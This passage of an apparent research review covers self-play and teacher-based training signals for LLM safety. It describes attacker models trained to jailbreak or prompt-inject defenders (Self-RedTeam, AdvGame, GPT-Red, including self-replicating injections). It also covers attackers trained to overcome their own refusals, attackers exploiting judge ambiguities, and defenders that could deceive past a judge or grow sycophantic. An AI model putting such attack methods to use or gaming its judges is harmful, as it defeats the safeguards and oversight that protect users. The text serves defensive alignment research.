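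According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely. At such an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. Suppose the defender answered one prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, and the two policies would not be at equilibrium.

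Scoring refusals at zero gives the defender a safe fallback, which the proof needs, and still leaves a higher score for answers that are both safe and useful. In the experiments, however, refusing a harmful request earns more than giving a harmless answer that engages with it. The proof still holds for harmful requests, because it only needs a refusal to score better than an unsafe answer.

A bigger gap is that the proof assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas language models sample their answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least zero. A defender whose safe answers to a prompt earned 0.25 on average could answer it unsafely one time in five and still meet that bound.

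Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. It also does not guarantee that the training signal will last indefinitely. At the equilibrium it describes, no unsafe answers remain, so the safety signal has faded completely. This fading would mean success, because the attacker was free to try every prompt.

In practice, attackers have less freedom. Self-RedTeam's attacker must follow rules, such as keeping a harmful request harmful when rewriting it, so the guarantee covers only attackers that obey those rules. A model that refuses to write some kinds of attack narrows the guarantee in the same way. The defender could be safe against every attack the model will write and still fail against other attacks.

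### What a live attacker adds

Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested their models on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests. Self-play cut the attack success rate from 23.7% to 9.4% for the aligned Llama 3.1 8B, and from 47.8% to 13.8% for the version with refusal removed.

To measure the attacker's contribution, the researchers also trained each model only as a defender, on fixed prompts. Both kinds of run included some of the model's own ordinary helpful answers, to keep it useful.

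| Starting model | Attacks the attacker refused to write | Attack success before training | After training on fixed prompts | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 23.7% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal removed | 7.2% | 47.8% | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.1% | 36.5% | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04% | 30.3% | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

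The live attacker did better than fixed prompts in every comparison, but its advantage was smallest when it refused most often. The gain was only 0.8 points for the aligned Llama, compared with 11.3 points for the refusal-removed version, as one would expect if alignment weakens the attacker.

Other runs complicate that reading. Without the ordinary helpful answers, the aligned Llama reached 3.5% with self-play, against 11.1% with fixed prompts. That is a larger relative gain than the refusal-removed version made under the same conditions. Some of these gains probably come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. In that run, the aligned model complied with 85.2% of harmless requests that look suspicious, compared with 95.2% after training on fixed prompts. The refusal-removed model's improvement in the table came with a similar drop in compliance relative to fixed prompts, 80.6%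 against 89.4%.

The refusal figures come from attacks sampled in the second half of training and classified by a separate model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that safety alignment can "leak" into the attacker role because both roles share weights. They attribute Llama's high rate to its known tendency to refuse too much, since the Qwen models are also aligned and almost never refused. So alignment alone doesn't stop a model from attacking itself. The 7.2% for the refusal-removed model is harder to interpret. Training as a defender may have taught the shared weights to refuse again, but samples from only the second half of training can't show whether refusals rose.

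Self-RedTeam can still train the defender when the attacker refuses to rewrite prompts, because half of the seed prompts go to the defender unchanged. If the attacker refused every time, the method would be close to ordinary training on fixed prompts.

Reward can also train away the reluctance to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues used ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen models as attackers, separate from the defender, and report that the attackers learned to overcome their refusals. A judge scored each attack prompt as well as the defender's answer, so the attacker could learn even when no attack succeeded. Their reasoning attackers often recognized the task as adversarial and censored themselves, so the researchers added a reward for the reasoning and set it to zero whenever the model backed out. They also found that uncensored models were not automatically good attackers, so both willingness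 to attack and skill at attacking needed training.

### What comes from outside

Self-RedTeam gets part of its signal from outside sources. The WildGuard classifier judges each round, and an existing dataset, WildJailbreak, supplies the seed requests. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues replaced WildGuard with the newer Qwen3Guard for Qwen2.5 7B, 8 of 11 safety measures improved, and the average improvement across all the tests was 4%, so the quality of the judge matters too.

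The seeds limit how far competition can renew the signal. The attacker has to stay on the seed's topic, so it can find new ways to disguise a harmful request but not a kind of harm that the dataset leaves out.

Competition is also limited by the kinds of attack the attacker can make. During training, the defender's share of harmless answers levelled off near 100%, so the attacker had almost stopped finding harmful ones. The researchers then tested the trained models with X-Teaming, an outside system that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. It succeeded on 80% of the harmful behaviors tested on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 88% before training. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only a single message, so training could not include attacks of this kind, and the signal ran low while the model still had many failures.

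### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker that finds one successful trick may repeat it, and the defender then learns to resist only that trick. To see whether training the defender alongside the attacker prevents this, Liu, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from self-play and about 250 from training against a fixed defender into 35 tactics. One tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks against the fixed defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

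They also computed an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$ and $q_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. This number is 1 if the attacker uses a single tactic and 35 if it uses all 35 equally. It was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender. Self-play more than doubled the variety, but three tactics still accounted for 82% of the attacks in self-play.

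Two other groups found that a live defender was not enough to keep attacks diverse. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both sides with GRPO and saw the attacks become less diverse over time, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that in early self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of strategies. Self-RedTeam's runs stopped after 200 steps, so its attacks might also have become less diverse with longer training. The algorithms differ too, so these results don't show which difference matters.

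Wallace and colleagues' solution was to use many defenders with different strengths. In one test they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. A developer training only one model can't do this unless it keeps or borrows others.

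### Progress or going in circles

Competition may keep giving both sides plenty of signal without making either stronger overall. The defender could learn to block one attack while forgetting how to block another, and the attacker could then return to the one the defender has forgotten.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, designed their method to prevent this. One model again plays both roles, starting from 5,000 harmful goals taken from existing datasets. An outside judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (a complete failure), and the rewards are

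$$r^{\text{att}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r^{\text{def}}=\frac{5-S}{4}=1-r^{\text{att}}$$

where $S$ is the judge's score. The method stores goals for which the attacker failed and prompts on which the defender failed. It replays them during training, favoring those with low rewards and those it has rarely replayed, and drops each one once the model handles it.

Without replay, both rewards fluctuated around 0.5 with no upward trend, which the researchers interpret as a cycle of forgetting. But the two rewards add up to 1 in each round, so they would also stay flat if both sides improved at the same rate. The final results at least partly support this second explanation. GCG, a standard automated attack, succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B 85.2% of the time with no defense, 4.7% after self-play without replay, and 1.7% after self-play with replay.

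The stored failures give better evidence that competition renews the signal. The number of stored cases levelled off at about 80 for each role by step 75, and after that new defender failures kept replacing old ones that the model had learned to handle. If the signal had been fading, the store should have shrunk. In the same experiments, the shared model had lower attack success rates than two separate models in all 24 comparisons, which counts against the objection from Paulus and colleagues that one set of weights should not play both roles.

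A more direct way to detect circling is to test attackers against defenders from other stages of training. If the contest is circular, a late attacker will beat the current defender but may do badly against older ones. Wallace and colleagues ran this test on tasks where the attacker tries to make a model violate its developer's instructions. Early attackers were poor, and later ones were better at breaking defenders from nearly every stage. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside the training set also rose fairly steadily and ended higher than that of defenders trained against attackers that did not learn.

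This is the best evidence that both sides can keep improving. However, the attacker in these controlled experiments started as a helpful-only model, so the experiments can't show whether an aligned model would have made the same progress.

### GPT-Red at full scale

Wallace and colleagues then trained GPT-Red, an attacker that specializes in prompt injection. In a direct injection, a message tries to override instructions from someone with more authority, such as the developer. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red earns reward when an injection succeeds. A defender earns reward for resisting the injection and finishing its original task, so it can't win by refusing to work. GPT-Red can also try attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting one.

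The full run started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-5.5 could be trained into such an attacker, which suggests that alignment need not prevent a model from supplying the signal. Even without this training, GPT-5.5 matched human attackers when asked to write a single attack. But Wallace and colleagues do not specify whether the starting weights had the full safety training of the public model, which weakens this evidence.

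Training did allow GPT-Red to find more failures. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of new scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

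OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

That 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts, shows how quickly the signal can fade once the attacker stops learning. If GPT-Red resumed training on direct injections against GPT-5.6 alone, only about 0.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Continuing the contest would require a stronger attacker, more search per attack, partial credit for near misses, or weaker defenders alongside GPT-5.6.

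Wallace and colleagues withheld some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, along with whole types of task, from GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, which leaves plenty of failures to train on. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI disclosed another weakness in September. GPT-Red had found in simulations that agents copied an injection into their own emails and files, and OpenAI plans to train future models against this.

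OpenAI calls the process a "flywheel" in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker and each stronger attacker helps train a more robust model. Over six months it trained a series of increasingly strong attackers, and each new GPT model became harder to attack. But it also gave each successive attacker more computing power, so the series doesn't show how much of the attackers' improvement came from better defenders. The controlled experiments offer some evidence that better defenders helped, because attackers trained without a defender that was also learning did worse against unfamiliar models and were more likely to settle on a few strategies.

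GPT-Red is also only loosely an example of a self-generated signal. It is a separate model, descended from GPT-5.5, that attacked GPT-5.6, and OpenAI keeps it apart from the models it releases. People built the training environments, largely by converting existing tasks, and those environments supplied the goals and checks. This arrangement gives a developer a renewed signal, but the model being aligned does not produce it alone.

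Results from different groups are also hard to compare, because each group mostly tests its own attackers and defenders. *ACEA* (2026), which proposes a shared testing arena, notes that existing training methods provide no common setting where any attacker can be tested against any defender.

### From prompt injection to deceit

Competition's success with prompt injection may not extend to character traits such as deceit. Training could in principle reward an attacker for finding situations in which a model misleads people, and reward the model for staying honest. Whether this would work depends largely on how well someone can check if the model was honest.

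Failures are unusually clear in prompt injection. In many of OpenAI's direct injection tasks, a program checks whether the model revealed a secret number or broke a formatting rule. Even so, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases, in which the program counted a reasonable answer as a failure. No such program exists for requests that a model should refuse, so OpenAI used written criteria to score how close an answer came to the most harmful possible one, and added filters to stop attackers from gaming the score.

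GPT-Red had less training on those requests, so its results are weaker evidence about them. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes a separate automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. The company says it will keep running automated attacks while the model is in use, so it evidently thinks there may be more failures to find.

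Deceit is harder to judge than either. A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a judge needs to know the truth and have some evidence of what the model believed. If the judge is unreliable, the attacker can earn reward by provoking mistakes that look like lies. The defender can earn reward by becoming more honest, or by deceiving in ways that the judge misses. The equilibrium theorem doesn't help here, because its "safe" means only that the judge scores the answer as safe.

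There is little direct evidence on whether honesty improves as a side effect of competition. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested their aligned models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model picks the true answer over a common misconception. Self-play with ordinary helpful answers raised or lowered the scores by at most about one percentage point. TruthfulQA tests knowledge more than deceit, so this is only weak evidence that training against harmful requests leaves honesty unchanged. Wallace and colleagues did not rely on competition to keep GPT-Red honest, and mixed ordinary training tasks into its run partly for that purpose.

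A program can check for some kinds of deceit. If a coding agent reports that it ran tests, a log can show whether it did. An attacker could earn reward for finding tasks that provoke false reports, and the contest would work much as it does for prompt injection. Lies about a model's own intentions leave no comparable record, so competition could renew that part of the signal only if the judge can already recognize them.

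## The case for taking part of the contrast from another model

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack and GPT-5.6 to resist, so it did not need one model that was good at both. A general argument for dividing the work this way is that safety training is meant to make harmful behavior hard to elicit with any prompt, while a self-generated signal depends on a prompt that reliably elicits it. If safety training fully succeeds, that prompt stops working and the signal is gone. If the developer shields the prompt from the training, anyone who discovers a similar one can use it against the released model.

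With two models, the developer can make one as safe as possible for release and make the other as good at misbehaving as possible and keep it private. The model under training still writes some of the answers it learns from, so only part of the contrast comes from the other model. That part need not shrink as the model under training becomes safer. However, two models differ in many ways besides safety, and training can pick up any of those differences.

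### Separate attacker and defender

Paulus and colleagues based their method, AdvGame, on this argument. They also argue that when the two roles share weights, updates for one affect the other, which can make attacks less varied or lead the attacker to refuse.

As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker disguises a harmful or harmless seed request. Here, though, it writes two versions, and the defender answers each one twice. A judge model rejects versions that change the seed's meaning and picks the better answer to each remaining version. For a harmful seed, that is the answer that better deflects the request by offering safe information on a related subject. The judge then compares the better answers to decide which version misled the defender more. The attacker and defender both train on these choices with DPO.

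The judge compares answers, so it picks a winner even when both are safe. The defender therefore keeps getting pairs when GRPO with safe-or-unsafe scores would give it no training signal. Those pairs teach it to deflect more skillfully, though the winner is close to random when the two answers are nearly equal.

Paulus and colleagues reject a zero-sum reward, under which the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly. They argue that the attacker could win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Their method instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. This objection has less force against Self-RedTeam, because WildGuard would probably classify gibberish as harmless, and the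 attacker would then gain nothing from it on a harmful request.

The idealized game has a single equilibrium, at which the defender's answers to a rewritten request $x$ follow

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reward implied by the judge's preferences, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ have the same roles as in DPO. The attacker does not appear in the formula. It decides which requests the defender practices on, but it doesn't change the best way to answer any of them. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in the experiments, an answer whose reward is one unit lower becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to its starting odds. It never becomes impossible, so this equilibrium doesn't promise complete safety.

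The table gives attack success rates on disguised requests from four test sets, and the share of harmless requests from WildJailbreak that each model answered. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people shared online. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the figures don't match those Liu, Jiang and colleagues obtained with other judges.

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
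|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 2.1% | 69.9% |

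AdvGame was clearly safer than Self-RedTeam on Qwen. On Llama, where the attacker was the copy with its refusals removed, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, and its defender refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. However, AdvGame preserved general ability much better. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 after AdvGame but fell to 13.6 after Self-RedTeam.

Paulus and colleagues also ran outside attack methods directly against the trained Llama models. PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded 9.1% of the time against AdvGame and 23.7% against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which adds unreadable strings, succeeded about equally often against both (24.4% and 25.3%). AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so its defender never trained against such strings.

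Keeping the weights separate probably accounts for only part of this, judging by the variants that Paulus and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (shared weights) | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with scores and GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
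| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Newest weights write the training data | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

AdvGame's GRPO version is the most similar to Self-RedTeam. It has separate weights and swapped goals, and it beats Self-RedTeam by only a small margin on two of the three tests. Most of the remaining improvement depends on the pairwise judge and on a technique that steadies training by generating the training data with a running average of each model's recent weights. Without that average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, although its two roles still had separate weights. None of these variants puts both roles in one model while keeping everything else the same. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* did compare shared with separate weights, and the shared model was safer.

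The claim that one set of weights cannot do both jobs is still supported mostly by argument. A direct test would be to give the attacker's prompt to a released model that had trained in both roles, and measure how much harmful output an outsider could get from it. The practical case for a second model is stronger, because a second model avoids refusals like the aligned Llama's.

### Better answers from a teacher

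A developer can also create contrast by having another model write the good answers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training* to give small models one of 11 personalities, such as humorous, loving or devoted to human flourishing. For each personality, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. They gave the constitution to a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, with instructions to embody it, and used its replies to a set of prompts as the chosen answers. The student model replied to the same prompts with no special instructions, and its replies became the rejected answers, so neither model had to be prompted to misbehave.

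A refusal can work well as the rejected answer in this setup, because the training is meant to change the model's manner, and two refusals can differ in manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B said only that it couldn't help. The version trained to be caring also declined, but gently suggested healthier approaches.

After DPO, the student alone wrote the next set of training data, which consisted of 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned it on this data to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. To measure the result, they had models choose silently between pairs of traits and had a judge infer each choice from the model's replies. Across Llama, Qwen and Gemma students, the average correlation between trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it, so the three models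 had moved towards the same characters. But the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher that wrote the chosen answers, so the measure may partly reflect how much the students sound like the teacher.

This contrast also fades once the student's ordinary replies match the teacher's, as SPIN's did with human answers. Whether that is a success depends on the teacher, because the student learns to imitate its faults too. A developer with the most capable model has no stronger teacher to use, but a less capable model can still be the teacher if it behaves better than the student.

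### Pairs from weaker models

The chosen answer may not even have to be as good as the student's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers when both are worse than what it already writes. In a toy test, Llama 3.2 3B put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO instead raised the average to 81.1 when the chosen answers had three headings and the rejected ones had two, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with three headings in each answer had almost no effect, so the model had learned to add headings from the difference between the two answers.

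The same idea worked in a realistic setting. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with instruction tuning but no preference training, on pairs in which the chosen answer came from Qwen2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 it reached with the official Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger models and GPT-4o. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Its average over eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, without any training answers better than those it could already give.

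Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about simple linear classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training improves the student if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 N>0$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines for the student and for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In many dimensions the errors of unrelated models point in almost unrelated directions, so $N$ is usually small and the gap between the teachers dominates.

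The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ shrinks as the student improves, from about 0.35 for a student that is right 80% of the time to about 0.001 for one that is right 99% of the time. With the same two teachers, the useful part of the signal is therefore about 350 times smaller for the better student, while the largest possible value of the harmful part is only about 15 times smaller. Outside contrast stays the same size as the student improves, but the student gains less from it and the teachers' mistakes matter more.

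Outside models can also be too close in quality to provide useful contrast. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen2.5 models and found that results improved as the gap in quality grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of language models, describes an attempt to improve older preference data by using better models to write the answers. This brought no benefit, probably because both answers in each pair were now too good. Pairs built to have a larger gap worked significantly better.

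A more capable model isn't necessarily a safer one, however. The Qwen pair that worked best on general benchmarks lowered the student's average on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5. Refusal of plain harmful requests stayed the same, but resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because the chosen model, the 3B Qwen, was easier to jailbreak than the rejected 1.5B one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen model in their Llama pair resisted jailbreaks better than the rejected one (80.5 against 74.4), yet the student's resistance still fell to 82.0. The official Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts, which were the same in all these datasets, because a student can't learn a difference in safety from prompts that never bring one out.

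### Learning the wrong difference

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the student can learn any trait that differs between the two writers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one such trait, sycophancy, in Olmo 3 7B. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers and measured how often the models gave in. Olmo's rate rose from 12% to 32% during its DPO stage. In about half of the training pairs, Qwen3 32B had written the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model.

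Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Blank and colleagues then trained students on 15 pairs of teachers and found that the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation among the students.

A developer reading the data would probably miss the problem, because only 11 examples in the whole dataset contain a user correcting a fact, and none shows a model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an automated method made little difference, which suggests that the trait is spread thinly over the entire set. The results with reversed labels show that a weak model without a bad trait can also help a developer remove it. But training on reversed labels also teaches the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers. When Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs of Llama answers, the student's average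 fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

Formatting can leak in the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single irrelevant feature $f$, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which answer is the chosen one:

$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_f(\theta_c)-p_f(\theta_r)\big|$$

where $p_f(\theta_c)$ and $p_f(\theta_r)$ are the shares of answers with the feature from the chosen and rejected writers. If one writer uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%, a rule that looks only for bullet points is right 80% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the two writers' habits stay the same.

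Curci and colleagues tested this on answers to math problems. A simple classifier that used only formatting scored the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. During training, students given single-pair data separated chosen from rejected answers far more accurately than students given data from many models, but their benchmark scores improved less. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.80 points on average from preference data that used many writer models and a judge, but lost 0.14 with data from single pairs.

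These results conflict with the large gains that Geng and colleagues got from single pairs. The two groups used different students, pairs and benchmarks, so a single pair can evidently work well but isn't a safe default. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without a judge, the average improved for three of the four students they tested, but the results did not match those from the judged data.

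The same problem arises when an aligned model writes every chosen answer and a helpful-only model writes every rejected one. A copy of the student with refusal removed is a better source of rejected answers, since it probably shares most of the student's style. But on harmful prompts, whether an answer is a refusal predicts its label almost perfectly. The developer also needs to include harmless prompts with helpful chosen answers, or the student can do well in training by refusing everything.

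### Old faults and new ones

An old checkpoint of the same model seems like an ideal source for part of the contrast. It already exists, has the same pretraining, and still shows the behaviors that later training removed. Two of the methods described earlier improved helpfulness by using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones.

For safety, the old model's faults may differ from those of the current model. A checkpoint from before safety training will explain how to pick a lock to anyone who asks. The current model may refuse that and fail only when someone spreads the request over several turns, or it may have a new fault, such as refusing harmless questions or telling users what they want to hear. The old checkpoint would then provide many examples of a fault that has already been fixed, but perhaps none of the current ones.

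The theorem for linear classifiers gives this worry a precise form. If the current model supplies the chosen labels and an old checkpoint the rejected ones, then $\alpha_c=\alpha_0$ and the condition becomes

$$\kappa=\alpha_0\,s-\alpha_r(1-\alpha_0^2)>0$$

where $s$ measures how far the errors of the two models point the same way. Training pushes the student away from everything the old checkpoint does, including what it does right. This helps only if the faults they share are large enough to outweigh that loss. If they share none, $s$ is zero, $\kappa$ is negative, and the pairs make the student worse. For a student that is right 80% of the time and a checkpoint that is right 70%, the correlation between their errors has to exceed about 0.53. Language models are far more complicated than these classifiers, but the formula shows that a gap in quality is not enough.

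Old answers may also be too easy to tell apart from new ones. A developer may have changed the typical length, tone and formatting of answers between two checkpoints, and a student can learn to recognize those changes without learning anything about safety. DPO then puts less weight on those pairs, so most of the training signal can be gone before the student has learned the intended lesson. Curci and colleagues paired models of different sizes, not different ages, so their results are only indirect evidence for this. The plateau that Geng and colleagues found suggests that a very wide gap brings no extra benefit, though the wide gap alone did no harm.

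Temporal Self-Rewarding partly avoids the problem because its rejected answers can come from either version, so the version's age doesn't fully determine the label. Saving checkpoints from several stages would add more variety, as would keeping recent checkpoints, whose faults are more likely to overlap with the current model's.

### If safety begins in pretraining

Keeping an early checkpoint helps only if the early model behaves badly, and developers may not always train one that does. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to be safe from the beginning. They scored web text for harm, rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the risks, and turned the worst into moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also inserted a warning marker into unsafe passages so the model would learn to recognize them.

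The resulting base model completed harmful prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a base model with standard pretraining. Safety fine-tuning brought both rates close to zero, but further fine-tuning on ordinary math problems raised attack success to 38.8% for the standard model and only 8.4% for the safety-pretrained one.

A base model like this would still be a usable source of bad answers. If every prompt were equally likely to draw an unsafe answer, 61% of prompts would yield both safe and unsafe answers in groups of eight, compared with 99% for the standard base model. The developer could perhaps raise that share by using the warning marker to elicit unsafe text, though Maini and colleagues used it only to steer away from such text. Turning the model into a skilled attacker might be harder, since its safety survived fine-tuning that undid much of the standard model's safety. But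 that fine-tuning was not designed to remove safety, so a deliberate attempt could still succeed.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) makes nearly the opposite recommendation. The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Making 4chan 10% of the data raised the base model's toxicity score on ToxiGen (0 to 100) from 41.4 to 49.5, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. After DPO, the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained only on clean text. When the researchers instead weakly shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity, the scores were 16.3 and 36.3. The benefit shrank when there was too much toxic data, and at 20% the score after DPO rose to 29.3.

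Li and colleagues think that a model with more exposure to toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so that training can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data. The DPO results suggest that a given contrast changes a model more when the model already represents the difference clearly. They don't show that the model trained with 4chan data would write better bad examples for its own training, because all the models learned from the same existing preference data.

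The two groups agree that removing bad material is not enough to make a model safe. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text, attack success after the math fine-tuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten harmful text lowered the rate to 33.6%, then adding refusals lowered it to 25.1% and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Warning markers lowered it further. The groups disagree about whether a model should see harmful text raw or with an explanation. Both studied small models, and toxicity is not the same as compliance with harmful requests, so neither result settles what a large developer should do.

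### Comparing the sources

| Source | What it supplies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Worse answers from the same lineage, with no extra training | It lacks the model's newer faults, changes in style can give away the label, and it may behave too well if safety began in pretraining |
| Helpful-only model | Harmful answers and attacks on request | It may attack badly without further training, and the developer has to guard it |
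| Weaker model | A cheap gap in general quality, and sometimes the absence of a bad trait | The gap in safety may be missing or reversed |
| Stronger teacher | Good answers, so that the student's ordinary ones can serve as the rejected half | The student can pick up the teacher's faults, the gap closes as the student catches up, and a leading developer may have no stronger model |

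## Whether aligned models can still produce bad conduct on request

A developer wouldn't need these outside sources if the aligned model still wrote convincing bad answers when asked. Asking would also avoid the sampling problem described earlier, because a model that rarely misbehaves in ordinary answers might misbehave most of the time when prompted to. Contrastive prompting relies on this ability. So does inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less when not asked.

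An aligned model asked to produce bad conduct can refuse, as the aligned Llama did for about a quarter of the attacks in Self-RedTeam. It can also accept the task and do it badly, for example by playing a con artist whose lies are unconvincing. Poor imitations are harder to notice than refusals, and a model that trains on them may learn to avoid only clumsy deceit.

### Paired prompts with base models

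In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced paired prompts with RLCD, one asking for a good answer and the other for a bad one, because two answers to the same prompt are often too alike for a model to label reliably. A classifier normally learns most from examples close to the line between good and bad, but only if their labels are right. Paired prompts give up some of those close cases in return for more accurate labels.

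To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on such pairs, and people compared its answers with those of the same model trained in other ways. One alternative had a model label two answers to the same prompt. Another, context distillation, fine-tuned the model only on answers to the good prompt. In each cell of the table, RLCD's score comes first, and a tie would be 4.5 to 4.5.

| RLCD compared with | Size of the model that wrote the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
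|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt pairs, labeled by a model | 7B | 5.62 to 3.38 | 5.88 to 3.12 |
| Same-prompt pairs, labeled by a model | 30B | 4.71 to 4.29 | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| Good answers only | 7B | 4.51 to 4.49 | 5.73 to 3.27 |
| Good answers only | 30B | 4.80 to 4.20 | 5.72 to 3.28 |

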